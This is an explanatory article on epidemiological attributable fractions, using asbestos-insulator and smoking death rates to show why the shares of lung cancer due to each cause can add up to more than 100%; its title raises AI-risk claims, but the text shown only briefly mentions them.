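# Smoking, asbestos and lung cancer: why the shares due to each cause can add up to more than 100%, and what this means for claims about AI risk

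## What does it mean to say that a share of cases is due to one cause?

Smoking and asbestos, a fibrous mineral that builders long used for insulation, both cause lung cancer. Epidemiologists, who study how often diseases occur in different groups of people and why, have worked out what share of lung cancer is due to each. In one well-known group of insulation workers who smoked, about 90% of lung cancer was due to smoking and about 80% to asbestos. People make similar statements about artificial intelligence, for example that some percentage of the risk of an AI catastrophe is due to misuse.

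In epidemiology, "due to" has a fairly exact meaning. The share of cases due to an exposure, called the attributable fraction, is the proportion of cases in a stated group that would not have occurred if that exposure had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. An exposure can be anything that might affect the chance of disease, such as a habit, a chemical at work or a gene.

### Rates and rate ratios

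A count of cases is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the group and how long it was observed. To calculate a rate, epidemiologists therefore divide the number of new cases (or deaths) by the total time for which they observed the group, measured in person-years. One person observed for a year contributes one person-year, and two people observed for six months each together contribute the same amount.

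In an example from Benichou (2007), *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, researchers follow 50 people for two years each, or 100 person-years in total, and see five cases. Assuming that all 50 people stay at risk until the end, the rate is 5/100, or 0.05 cases per person-year. Most cancers are far rarer, so researchers usually report cancer rates per 100,000 person-years. A rate of 10 per 100,000 person-years means about ten new cases a year among 100,000 people.

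Suppose workers who breathe the dust in some factory develop a certain cancer at a rate of 10 per 100,000 person-years, while the rate among otherwise similar people who do not breathe it is 2. The second rate is the background rate, meaning the rate among people without the exposure being studied. It is above zero because the cancer has other causes, some of them unknown. The rate ratio is the workers' rate divided by the background rate, or 10/2 = 5.

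### The attributable fraction among the exposed

Suppose that the dust is the whole reason for the difference between 10 and 2. Without it, the workers would have had the background rate, and eight of every ten cases among them would not have occurred. The attributable fraction is 80%. With R1 for the rate among the exposed and R0 for the background rate:

attributable fraction = (R1 − R0) / R1

Dividing top and bottom by R0, and writing RR for the rate ratio R1/R0, gives the form that most textbooks print:

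attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

For the dust this is 4/5, or 80% again. A rate ratio of 2 gives 50%, and a ratio of 10 gives 90%. The fraction approaches 100% as the rate ratio grows, but it cannot reach it while the background rate is above zero.

The attributable fraction depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If the rates were 1,000 and 200 instead of 10 and 2, the fraction would still be 80%, but removing the dust would prevent 800 cases per 100,000 person-years instead of 8. A high attributable fraction can therefore occur with very few cases. A doctor also cannot use the fraction to tell which eight of ten sick workers are the extra cases. As Benichou points out, researchers can usually estimate how many extra cases an exposure produced without being able to identify them.

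### The fraction in a whole population

Most people never set foot in the factory. To find what share of all cases in a population is due to the dust, one has to bring in the unexposed, who also get the cancer. Let p be the proportion of the population that breathes the dust. The overall rate is then a weighted average of the two groups' rates:

overall rate = p × R1 + (1 − p) × R0 = R0 × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

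Without the dust the overall rate would be R0. The population attributable fraction is the difference between the overall rate and R0, divided by the overall rate, and R0 cancels:

population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

The dust is equally dangerous in every row of the table, with a rate ratio of 5, and only the proportion of people who breathe it changes.

| Proportion exposed | Overall rate per 100,000 person-years | Population attributable fraction |
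|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.08 | 4% |
| 5% | 2.4 | 17% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 44% |
| 50% | 6 | 67% |
| 100% | 10 | 80% |

A population attributable fraction therefore describes a particular population at a particular time. The 44% can't be assumed to hold in a country with fewer such factories, and the 4% doesn't mean that the dust is fairly harmless.

There is another way to the same number. Miettinen (1974), in *Proportion of Disease Caused or Prevented by a Given Exposure*, starts from the cases and multiplies the proportion of them that had the exposure by the attributable fraction among the exposed. When 20% of the population breathes the dust, that 20% supplies about 56% of the cases, and 56% of 80% is again 44%. (None of the cases among the unexposed can be due to the dust, so they add nothing.)

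The measure grew out of early research on smoking. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, describe a calculation that the British epidemiologist Richard Doll made at the start of the 1950s. There were 11,189 lung cancer deaths in his figures for England and Wales, and he calculated that there would have been 1,875 if nobody had smoked. The difference, 9,314 deaths, is 83% of the total. Doll drew on a case-control study, in which researchers compare the past habits of people with and without the disease. Such a study does not yield rates by itself, but in 1951 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield published a method for recovering them.

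Morton Levin derived the general formula in 1953, also for smoking and lung cancer. The online lesson *What is population attributable fraction?* retraces his steps. He took the proportion (r − 1)/r of smokers' cases as due to smoking, where r is the rate ratio, and divided those cases by all cases in the population. Levin called the result "attributable risk". Benichou mentions a count of as many as 16 names for it since then, which is one reason newcomers find the literature hard to follow.

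### What the fraction assumes

The formula gives a percentage for any two rates, even if the exposure doesn't cause the disease. For example, people who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people who don't, so the formula would give a sizeable percentage for matches. The percentage is the share of cases due to the exposure only if the exposure causes the difference in rates.

This can go wrong even when the exposure really is a cause, if exposed people also differ in some other way that affects their risk. Epidemiologists call this confounding. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented population in which high blood pressure and lack of exercise both raise the risk of a disease. Among active people, the risk is 10% with normal blood pressure and 15% with high blood pressure. Among inactive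 people, it is 20% and 30%. So high blood pressure multiplies the risk by 1.5 in either group. Given how many people fall into each group, 15% of the whole population gets the disease, and 12% would get it if nobody had high blood pressure. The correct fraction of cases due to high blood pressure is therefore 3/15, or 20%.

But people with high blood pressure in this population are also more likely to be inactive. Someone who ignored exercise would find a risk of 20% among people with high blood pressure and about 11% among the rest, which gives a fraction of about 27%. This figure wrongly attributes some of the harm from inactivity to high blood pressure. Putting the corrected ratio of 1.5 into Levin's formula still gives a slightly wrong answer, 18.4%, because the formula treats people with high blood pressure as if they were otherwise like everyone else. Miettinen's formula gives the right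 answer. The error can be larger in real studies. Benichou cites one on oral cancer in which adjustment reduced the share due to smoking from 51.3% to 30.6% and the share due to alcohol from 52.2% to 37.0%.

One also has to say what level of exposure the exposed are compared with, because a different level would give a different fraction. For the dust, the obvious level is zero, since a person can breathe none, but nobody has a blood pressure of zero. For heart disease, Miettinen takes a diastolic pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading) of 75 to 84 as the reference level. The fraction for pressures of 85 and above then measures how many fewer cases there would be if those people had pressures of 75 to 84. It does not measure what would happen if their pressures were spread over the whole range below 85.

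The definition of the exposure matters for the same reason. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) gives the extreme example of treating being over 15 years old as a risk factor for breast cancer, which makes the attributable fraction 100%. That figure is true in a sense, but we learn nothing about breast cancer from it.

Finally, everything else has to stay the same, which in practice it often does not. Mansournia and Altman note that people who give up smoking may also drink less, so the resulting change in heart disease would not be due to smoking alone. People who would have died of lung cancer caused by smoking would also live longer, and some of them would later die of heart disease. No real programme removes an exposure completely. For partial reductions, epidemiologists use the generalised impact fraction, which compares the present level of exposure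 with a lower one that is not zero.

Levine goes further than most, arguing that the fraction has a clear meaning as a forecast only if one can name an intervention that would lower the risk of the exposed to that of the unexposed and change nothing else. Her example is obesity. A campaign that persuaded people to eat better and move more would affect deaths differently from mass liposuction, even if both removed the same amount of fat, and the attributable fraction for obesity need not match either result. This seems right for forecasts. It matters less for questions about the past, such as how many of the workers' cancers would not have occurred without the dust, though even there one has to imagine a specific way the dust could have been absent.

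### Removal and responsibility

Under these conditions, an attributable fraction is the proportion by which the number of cases would have been lower without the exposure. Readers can easily mistake it for the exposure's share of the blame, both because of the words "due to" and because most everyday percentages are parts of a divided whole. The formula compares the actual world with one that lacks a single exposure, holding all other exposures fixed, and does not divide the cases among causes.

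Levine distinguishes the two readings and rejects the idea that the fraction partitions causality. Similarly, when a disease needed two exposures and a different party was responsible for each, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins regard dividing the compensation between the parties as a legal problem, not a scientific one. The fraction can also understate how many cases the exposure contributed to, because it leaves out people who would have fallen ill later without it. In an example from Greenland and Robins's 1988 paper, *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, radiation brings each of 24 leukaemias forward by five years, but only 6 of them count as extra cases after 20 years.

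### Component causes

The idea that blame can be divided among causes goes with the idea that each case has only one cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, trace this second idea to childhood experience with things like light switches. When a child flips a switch and the light comes on, the switch seems to be the cause, but the light also needs power in the lines, sound wiring and a working bulb. We single out the switch because it is usually the last part to change and the only one we have to touch.

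Rothman and Greenland define a cause of a particular case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which the case would not have occurred when it did, other conditions being fixed. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease and in which every condition is needed. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Smoking is a component cause of many lung cancers but is not sufficient for any of them, since many smokers never get the disease. Smokers who do get it must have had some other component cause, perhaps a genetic susceptibility. Several different sets can produce the same disease, and some of those that produce lung cancer do not include smoking, which is why people who have never smoked get it too.

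Their other example is a broken hip. A person suffers a head injury that permanently disturbs their balance. Many years later, they walk down an icy path in a strong wind, in the wrong shoes and with no handrail, and they fall and break a hip. If either the head injury or the ice had been absent, the hip would not have broken, at least not that day. Gritting the path would have been enough to prevent the fracture, even if nobody had known about the head injury.

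How strong a component cause looks in the statistics depends on how common the other causes it acts with are. Greenland and Robins mention phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that can lead to severe intellectual disability, but only in people whose diet contains more than a certain amount of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population where everyone eats very little phenylalanine, the share of intellectual disability attributable to the gene is close to zero. If the same people ate an ordinary diet, the share would rise, even though the gene and the way it acts would be unchanged.

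The 80% for the factory dust means that in eight cases out of ten, the dust was one of several components and the case would not have happened without it. It does not mean that the dust acted alone in those cases, or that it was 80% responsible for each case. Any other component that was equally indispensable in those eight cases would also have them counted as due to it. Likewise, the broken hip counts as a case due to the ice and again as a case due to the head injury, so the shares for separate causes can add up to more than 100%.

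## What did the studies of asbestos insulators find?

The figures of 90% and 80% come from insulation workers in the United States and Canada, who covered pipes and boilers with materials containing asbestos. Doctors had suspected since the 1930s that asbestos caused lung cancer, because they kept finding the cancer in people with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs from asbestos dust. But many of those reports came from autopsies, and unusual cases were more likely to be autopsied. Doll published better evidence in 1955, from a study of 113 men who had each spent at least 20 years in dusty asbestos factory work. Eleven of them had died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected. Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, later called the study brilliant in *Cancer Risk of Asbestos Exposure*.

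In these studies, the expected number of deaths is the number the group would have had if its members had died at the same rates as men in the general population, adjusted for age and usually for calendar year.

### The New York and New Jersey union

Compared with factory workers, insulators were a harder test of whether asbestos causes cancer, because they handled it only part of the time and often worked in the open air. They were also easy to trace, since their union kept good records and few men left the trade. In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964) took all 632 men who belonged to two New York-area branches of the union at the end of 1942 and followed them through 1962. They left out the first 20 years after each man's first exposure, because cancers from asbestos seldom appear that early.

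Forty-five of the men died of cancer of the lung or its lining, 6.8 times the 6.6 deaths expected at the general population's rate. Forty-two had lung cancer and three had mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

Smoking was the obvious alternative explanation. The researchers did not know the dead men's smoking habits, so they worked out the most that smoking could explain. They estimated that if every man in the United States had smoked a pack or more a day, the national lung cancer rate would have been about 3.4 times as high as it was. A workforce of only heavy smokers would therefore have had just half the rate they found. Interviews with 320 survivors also showed that many had never smoked cigarettes regularly. This is a strong argument that asbestos caused many of the deaths, but it can't show how asbestos affects men who don't smoke.

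### Adding the smoking histories

At the start of 1963, 370 of the 632 men were still alive, and this time the researchers recorded each man's smoking habits. They interviewed 338 in person and collected information on the rest by telephone or post, or from union secretaries and relatives. The results were published in 1968 and republished in Spanish as *Exposición al asbesto, tabaquismo y neoplasia* (Selikoff, Hammond and Churg, 1999).

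Of the 370 men, 283 had smoked cigarettes regularly and 87 had not (39 of the 87 smoked pipes or cigars). Over the next 52 months, 24 of the cigarette smokers died of lung cancer. The expected number for men with their smoking habits was about three, based on an American Cancer Society study of 440,000 men whose habits were known. None of the other 87 men died of lung cancer. The researchers estimated that an insulator who smoked had about eight times the risk of other smokers and 92 times the risk of men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos. These two figures imply that smoking alone raised the risk about elevenfold.

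Only 0.18 lung cancer deaths were expected among the non-smokers, so finding none does not mean that asbestos was harmless without cigarettes. If asbestos had multiplied their risk by five, the expected number would have been 0.9, and a group with 0.9 expected deaths has none about 40% of the time. The researchers recognized this and concluded only that asbestos did not lead to an extremely high risk among non-smokers.

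Hammond and Selikoff (1972), in *Relation of cigarette smoking to risk of death of asbestos-associated disease*, followed the same 370 men to the end of 1971. By then, 41 of the cigarette smokers had died of lung cancer, as had one of the other 87 men, who smoked cigars. Hammond and Selikoff still considered it uncertain whether insulation work raised the risk of lung cancer in non-smokers at all.

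### The national study

Settling the question required many more men, so on 1 January 1967 Selikoff and Hammond registered the union's entire membership in the United States and Canada, 17,800 men. About 120 local branches reported members' deaths, and for each death the researchers collected the death certificate and, where they could, X-rays, hospital records and tissue. The researchers also used a questionnaire to ask the men about smoking. Of the men registered, 9,590 had a history of cigarette smoking, 2,066 did not, and the smoking habits of the other 6,144 were unknown.

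Hammond, Selikoff and Herbert Seidman published the analysis of deaths by smoking habit in 1979, as *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates*, with follow-up to the end of 1976. It seems to cover only the men who had reached 20 years since their first exposure, because its counts of asbestosis deaths (160 on the best medical evidence and 76 on death certificates alone) are the same as those for the 12,051 men past the 20-year mark in *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers in the United States* (Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman, 1980). The 1980 paper gives higher counts for the whole membership.

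The men without asbestos exposure came from the American Cancer Society's study of about a million men and women. The researchers picked more than 73,000 white men from that study who resembled insulators in some respects. They were not farmers, had no more than a high school education, and had worked with dust, fumes, vapours, gases, chemicals or radiation. The follow-ups of the two groups did not cover quite the same years, and lung cancer was becoming more common, so the researchers raised the comparison rates in line with the national trend.

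### The four rates

VCU's *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*, a student handout, reproduces the central table. The rates are lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years (person-years in an all-male group). The researchers weighted every group's rates to the ages of the insulators so that age differences would not distort the comparison.

| Group | Death rate | Excess over neither exposure | Rate ratio |
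|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Asbestos only | 58 | 47 | 5.2 |
| Smoking only | 123 | 111 | 10.9 |
| Both | 602 | 590 | 53.2 |

The rates are rounded, which is why 123 minus 11 appears as 111. Dividing 602 by 53.2 puts the background rate nearer 11.3.

In an additive pattern, asbestos and smoking each add their own deaths and have no further effect in combination. The men exposed to both would then have had a rate of 11 + 47 + 111 = 169, which is the background rate plus the two separate excesses. Their actual rate was 602, more than three times as high. In a multiplicative pattern, their rate ratio would be the product of the two separate ratios, 5.2 × 10.9, or about 57, which is close to the observed 53.2.

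Insulation work multiplied the death rate by about five whether or not a man smoked, and smoking multiplied it by a little over ten whether or not he worked with asbestos. But asbestos was associated with 479 extra deaths per 100,000 man-years among smokers, compared with 47 among non-smokers, because the same fivefold increase started from a much higher rate.

Deaths from mesothelioma, which asbestos causes and smoking does not, suggest that the smokers and the other men had breathed similar amounts of asbestos. This matters because heavier exposure, perhaps from dirtier jobs, could also have explained the smokers' higher rate of lung cancer. Among the 17,800 men followed to the end of 1975, Selikoff found 0.38 deaths from mesothelioma of the chest lining per 1,000 man-years among cigarette smokers and 0.39 among the rest. For lung cancer the rates were 3.50 and 0.33. None of these rates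 allow for age.

### How much the table can bear

The 58 is the least certain number because it rests on so few deaths. Selikoff's rates imply that only about six of the 427 lung cancer deaths in the whole membership by the end of 1975 were among insulators who had never smoked cigarettes. Muscat (1995) lists the 1979 analysis with 276 cases among exposed men, apparently including just four who had never smoked. With about six deaths, and allowing only for chance, the true rate ratio could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 11. With four, the range is wider. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) reports that a follow-up of insulators published in 2013 found a ratio of 3.6 for non-smokers without asbestosis.

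If the ratio for asbestos alone were 2, the multiplicative pattern would predict a ratio of about 22 for men with both exposures, and if it were 11, about 120. So the close match between 57 and 53 is partly luck, or at least nobody could have counted on it with so few deaths. The departure from the additive pattern is much more certain, because even a ratio of 11 for asbestos alone would give an additive rate of only about 235, far below the observed 602.

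Mistakes about smoking could also matter a good deal, because the questionnaire recorded habits once and men's habits changed. If one in twenty of the insulators recorded as non-smokers had really smoked, and died at the smokers' rate of 602, they would account for 30 of the 58 deaths per 100,000 man-years, and the true rate for non-smokers would be about 29. That would halve the ratio of 5.2 if the comparison group's records were perfect. If the comparison group had the same proportion of mistakes, its background rate would also drop by about half and the ratio would hardly change. A difference in accuracy between the two sets of records would distort the ratio, and this is harder to rule out when they come from separate studies. The table also groups light and heavy smokers together. Insulators were more likely than other men to have smoked, and if those who did also smoked more per day,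 part of the 602 is due to extra cigarettes.

The outside comparison group may have been healthier than average, as people who join volunteer studies tend to be. In the 1968 paper, the researchers had to scale up the Cancer Society's lung cancer rates to match national rates. An error that affected smokers and non-smokers in the comparison group equally would change the 5.2 and the 53.2 in the same proportion. It would not change the roughly tenfold difference between insulators who smoked and those who did not, because both rates come from the union's own members.

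The use of death certificates is probably a less serious problem than it looks. Among the insulators past the 20-year mark, certificates gave 397 deaths from lung cancer, while a review of the medical evidence gave 450. The table uses certificates. Correcting only the insulators' deaths would have raised their count by about 13% and left the errors in the comparison group's count in place.

Finally, the rates come from men who appear to have had substantial exposure to asbestos. In 1964 the researchers called the exposure relatively light and intermittent, but they were comparing it with work in asbestos factories and mines. In *Mortality Experience of Insulation Workers in the United States and Canada, 1943-1976*, Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman estimate that insulators breathed air with 4 to 12 asbestos fibres per millilitre on average, with much higher peaks. This estimate is partly a reconstruction,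 because hardly anyone had measured the dust before the mid-1960s. Asbestosis, which Klebe and colleagues regard as mainly a sign of substantial to heavy exposure, killed 160 of the 1,946 men who died after the 20-year mark.

The risk of dying of lung cancer depends heavily on how much asbestos a person breathed. In a factory that processed amosite, one type of asbestos, Selikoff found 3.9 times the expected lung cancer deaths among people who had worked there for three months or less, and 10.6 times among those who had stayed more than a year. The risk also changes with time since first exposure. Among the insulators, Selikoff and colleagues found that the ratio of observed to expected deaths rose from about 3.5 at 20 to 24 years after first exposure to about 6 at 30 to 34 years, and then fell. They thought it fell because smokers had died earlier, leaving a larger share of non-smokers among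 the survivors. A ratio of 5.2 is therefore an average over men at different stages, and does not apply to someone who spent one summer near asbestos.

### How the two exposures might act together

According to Klebe and colleagues, it is generally accepted that all commercial types of asbestos can cause lung cancer and that asbestos and tobacco smoke interact in causing it. They also describe a consensus that asbestos helps both to start a tumour and to make it grow, through genetic damage, faster cell division and lasting inflammation. Several mechanisms could explain why the combination is so dangerous. Smoke impairs the clearing of fibres from the upper airways, so more of them stay in the lungs, and it makes fibres stick more readily to the cells that line them. The fibres seem to help those cells take up and process polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, which are among the best understood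 carcinogens in smoke. Experiments support each of these steps, but the whole process is not fully understood, and a newer proposal, that asbestos makes lining cells change type, is still tentative. Researchers have also disagreed about the form and strength of the interaction, and about whether asbestos can cause lung cancer in a smoker who has no asbestosis, though Klebe and colleagues think it can. Pathologists cannot yet tell from a tumour or its mutations whether asbestos helped to cause it.

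## How can 90% of the deaths be due to smoking and 80% to asbestos?

Both figures follow from the four death rates in the national study of insulators: 11 per 100,000 man-years with neither exposure, 58 with asbestos only, 123 with smoking only and 602 with both. The 90% and the 80% apply only to the group with both exposures.

To find the share due to smoking, imagine that these same men had never smoked but had done the same work. If the differences between the groups are causal, their rate would have been 58 instead of 602:

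share due to smoking = (602 − 58) / 602 = 544/602 = 90.4%

To find the share due to asbestos, imagine that they had smoked just as much but worked in some other trade. Their rate would have been 123:

share due to asbestos = (602 − 123) / 602 = 479/602 = 79.6%

The two shares add up to 170%. But if the men had neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, their rate would have been 11 instead of 602, a reduction of 591/602, or 98.2%. This is the joint attributable fraction, the proportion of deaths that would not have occurred if all the named exposures had been absent. It can't exceed 100%, because the deaths prevented can't outnumber the deaths that occurred.

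The 58 comes from men with no history of cigarette smoking, so the 90.4% measures the effect of never having smoked. It does not measure how much a 50-year-old insulator would gain by giving up smoking now.

### Splitting the 602

Splitting the jointly exposed men's rate into four parts shows where the extra 70% or so comes from. The first part is the background rate of 11, which these men would have had anyway. Asbestos alone adds 58 − 11 = 47, and smoking alone adds 123 − 11 = 112 (111 before rounding). These three parts add up to 170. The remaining 432 deaths per 100,000 man-years, which neither exposure produces by itself, are the interaction excess.

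| Part of the rate | Deaths per 100,000 man-years | Share of the 602 | What would prevent these deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 11 | 1.8% | Removing neither exposure would help |
| Asbestos alone | 47 | 7.8% | Removing asbestos |
| Smoking alone | 112 | 18.6% | Removing smoking |
| Interaction excess | 432 | 71.8% | Removing either one |

The 432 deaths needed both exposures, so taking away either would have prevented them. They therefore belong in the calculation for smoking (112 + 432 = 544) and again in the calculation for asbestos (47 + 432 = 479). Adding the two shares counts the 47 and the 112 once each and the 432 twice. The sum of the shares is always the joint attributable fraction plus the interaction excess as a share of the total:

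98.2% + 71.8% = 170%

Klebe and colleagues make the same split using rate ratios. They divide the ratio of 53 for men exposed to both into 1 for the background, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the interaction. They add that nobody can divide the 38 between smoking and asbestos. This is because removing either exposure would remove all of it.

The two percentages can overlap, just as 90% of the pupils in a school can study French and 80% can study German, because many pupils study both. The overlap is easier to miss with causes of death, perhaps because a death certificate usually names one underlying cause and official tables of deaths by cause add up to 100%.

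Epidemiologists have long known this about the insulators. In 1988 Greenland and Robins described it as well known that the fractions for asbestos and smoking "can (and in fact do) sum to more than one". They were writing about compensation, where double counting could lead to overpayment. Suppose a worker with both exposures has lost $100,000, and each party responsible for an exposure must pay its attributable fraction of the loss. One would pay $90,400 and the other $79,600, so the worker would receive $170,000.

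Greenland and Robins suggest paying for the overlap only once. One party would pay for the 18.6% and the other for the 7.8%, and a court would divide the cost of the 71.8% between them. The worker would receive $98,200. They add that courts at the time usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay the full compensation, even when the worker smoked.

Other causes can overlap in the same way. Rothman and Greenland use invented rates of head and neck cancer: 1 per 100,000 person-years for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 (67%). These counts add up to 17, so at least 5 of the 12 cases must be in both. The four-part split gives 6, because one of the 12 is a background case and belongs in neither count.

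### Two different imagined pasts

Rowe, Powell and Flanders (2004), in *Why Population Attributable Fractions Can Sum to More Than One*, explain the same result in terms of the order in which causes are removed. Each attributable fraction is the share of deaths that would be avoided if that exposure were removed first, with all the others still in place. Deaths would fall by 90.4% if the insulators had worked with asbestos but not smoked, and by 79.6% if they had smoked but not worked with asbestos. These reductions are alternatives and cannot both happen in full.

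Removing asbestos prevents 479 deaths per 100,000 man-years if it is done first, but only 47 if smoking has already been removed, because the rate has by then fallen to 58. Removing smoking would already have prevented the other 432. Some methods for dividing credit between causes use this dependence on order. A health department that calculated the benefits of an anti-smoking campaign and of asbestos controls separately, and then added them, would expect to prevent 1,023 deaths per 100,000 man-years in a group that had only 602.

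Each estimate would still be right by itself. An official should expect to prevent about 90% of these deaths by eliminating only smoking, or about 80% by eliminating only asbestos. The sum of the estimates equals the share prevented by eliminating both exposures only if the interaction excess is zero.

### When the shares add up to more than 100%

Write R0 for the background rate, RA and RS for the rates with asbestos only and smoking only, and RAS for the rate with both. The sum of the two shares is then:

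(RAS − RA)/RAS + (RAS − RS)/RAS = 2 − (RA + RS)/RAS

The shares add up to more than 100% exactly when RAS is greater than RA + RS, meaning that the rate among people with both exposures is greater than the two single-exposure rates added together. For the insulators, the single-exposure rates add up to 58 + 123 = 181, and the rate among those with both exposures was 602.

This condition is slightly stricter than having a positive interaction excess. In an additive pattern, the jointly exposed rate is RA + RS − R0, because RA and RS both include the background rate. For the insulators, that would be 170. A rate of 175 would have been more than additive, but the shares would have added up to a little less than 100%. The shares add up to more than 100% only if the interaction excess is larger than the background rate, because the deaths counted twice have to outnumber the deaths not counted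 at all.

In the cohort studies pooled in *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, the risk ratios are 2.72 for asbestos alone, 6.42 for smoking alone and 8.90 for both. The combined effect is slightly more than additive, but the shares due to each cause add up to only about 97%.

The insulators pass the test by such a wide margin that weaknesses in the data make little difference. The share due to smoking compares insulators with other insulators, but it depends on the 58, which comes from a handful of deaths. If asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 2, the share due to smoking would be about 96%, and if it multiplied the risk by 11, about 80%. The share due to asbestos depends instead on the 123, which comes from the outside comparison group and may be too low. If the right figure for comparable smokers were 50% higher, about 185, the share due to asbestos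 would fall to 69%.

Even with the less favourable figure in both places, the shares would add up to about 149%. If only the 58 were changed, it would have to be 479, more than eight times what the researchers found, for the sum to fall to 100%. So the shares clearly overlap heavily, although the exact values of 90% and 80% are fairly uncertain.

### Multiplicative and negative interactions

If two exposures act multiplicatively, the sum takes a simple form. Let the first multiply the rate by a and the second by b, so that people with both have a rate ratio of ab. Without the first exposure, their ratio would be b, and the share due to the first is (ab − b)/ab = 1 − 1/a. By the same reasoning, the share due to the second is 1 − 1/b. The sum is:

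2 − 1/a − 1/b

With the insulators' ratios of 5.2 and 10.9, the two shares add up to 172%, close to the 170% calculated from the actual rates. When the effects of two exposures multiply, each exposure accounts for the same share of cases whether or not the other is present. Asbestos accounted for 81% of deaths (47 of every 58) among insulators who had never smoked, and 80% among those who had.

Even when the effects of two causes multiply, their shares add up to more than 100% only if the causes are strong enough. Two exposures that each double the rate give exactly 100%. If one multiplies the rate by only 1.5, the other has to more than triple it for the sum to exceed 100%. Two that each raise the rate by a fifth give a sum of only 33%.

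The interaction can also be negative, meaning that people with both exposures have fewer cases than an additive pattern would predict. The factory dust in the earlier example raised a cancer rate from 2 to 10 per 100,000 person-years. If a solvent in the same factory also raises the rate from 2 to 10, workers exposed to both would have a rate of 18 in an additive pattern. Suppose their actual rate is 12. Removing either the dust or the solvent would lower it to 10, so each accounts for only about 17% of their cases, and the two shares add up to about 33%. Removing both would lower the rate to 2, a reduction of 83%. The shares add up to less than this because the interaction excess is 12 − 18 = −6, or −50% of the total, and 83% − 50% = 33%.

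When either exposure would cause the harm without the other, removing only one prevents little of it, so adding the shares makes the two look less harmful than they are. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by a machine-gun bullet ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. They argue that the bullet caused his death, however little time he had left. Suppose that the shell would have killed him, and that we count deaths at the end of the day. He would still be dead by then if only the bullet or only the shell were removed, so the attributable fraction for each is zero in his case, although he would have lived if both had been absent.

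### More than two causes

With more exposures the sum can go higher. If k exposures act multiplicatively and multiply the rate by a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₖ, then among people who have all of them the shares add up to:

k − (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₖ)

If three exposures each multiply the rate by 5, each has a share of 80% and the shares add up to 240%, while removing all three would prevent 99.2% of the cases. As these multipliers grow, the sum approaches 100% times the number of exposures. It cannot exceed that, because no single share can be more than 100%.

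Rothman and Greenland write that the sum of the shares has no upper limit. This is possible because they do not fix the number of causes in advance. Every case of disease has many component causes, and each additional one we name adds its own share to the sum without reducing the others.

They also give an example in which the shares due to two causes add up to 200%. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks (lower legs), but only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. Every case needs both, so 100% of cases are due to the genes and 100% to the corn. But a farmer will notice only the cause that varies among his birds. One who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another, who keeps only the susceptible strain and gives some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that the cause is diet.

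The sum of the shares is also the average number of named exposures per case that, if removed alone, would have prevented the case. For the yellow shanks, this number is 2 for every bird. For the insulators exposed to both smoking and asbestos, it averages 1.7, so most of their deaths could have been prevented either by removing the smoking or by removing the asbestos.

### Which deaths needed both exposures?

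The four-part split has so far treated the 432 deaths as exactly those that needed both exposures, which requires an extra assumption about individuals. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, explain this assumption with an invented group of 1,000 people followed for ten years. The risk of lung cancer over that time is 1 in 1,000 with neither exposure, 5 in 1,000 with asbestos alone, 10 in 1,000 with smoking alone and 35 in 1,000 with both.

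If all 1,000 people have both exposures, there are 35 cases. One is a background case, four are due to asbestos alone, nine to smoking alone, and 21 to the combination. Removing smoking would prevent 9 + 21 = 30 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would prevent 4 + 21 = 25 cases (71%), so the shares add up to 157%. (The article gives 61% for asbestos and 147% for the sum, but 25/35 is 71%.) A multiplicative pattern would have produced 50 cases, so the shares can add up to more than 100% even when the joint effect is well short of multiplicative. In this example, they would do so with any total above 15 cases.

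In this example, Pearce and Greenland assume that neither exposure ever prevents the disease and that neither blocks the other's effect. To show why the second assumption matters, they take a group of two people. The first gets the disease if exposed to asbestos, to smoking, or to both. The second gets it only if exposed to both. The group's risk is therefore 0% with neither exposure, 50% with either one alone, and 100% with both. These risks are additive, with no interaction excess, even though the second person needed both exposures to fall ill.

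The risks would be the same if one person were susceptible only to asbestos and the other only to smoking, and then nobody would have needed both exposures. The same group rates can therefore be consistent with very different facts about the group's members. The interaction excess measures the number of cases that needed both exposures minus the number for which either one alone would have been enough.

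Among the insulators, between 72% and 80% of the lung cancer deaths needed both exposures if, as Pearce and Greenland assume, neither exposure prevents lung cancer. Deaths for which either exposure would have been enough must then be among the 47 per 100,000 man-years that asbestos produces by itself, so there can be at most 47 of them. If there were none, 432 deaths per 100,000 man-years needed both exposures, and if there were 47, 479 did. These limits take the rates at face value, and a correction to the rates would move both. Nobody can say which deaths needed both exposures.

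A case of lung cancer can require both exposures even if they acted in the lungs at different times. Pearce and Greenland point out that someone could get lung cancer because he smoked from age 18 to 20 and then worked with asbestos from 45 to 65. Smoking might act early in the cancer's development and asbestos late, but many other biological processes could produce the same rates.

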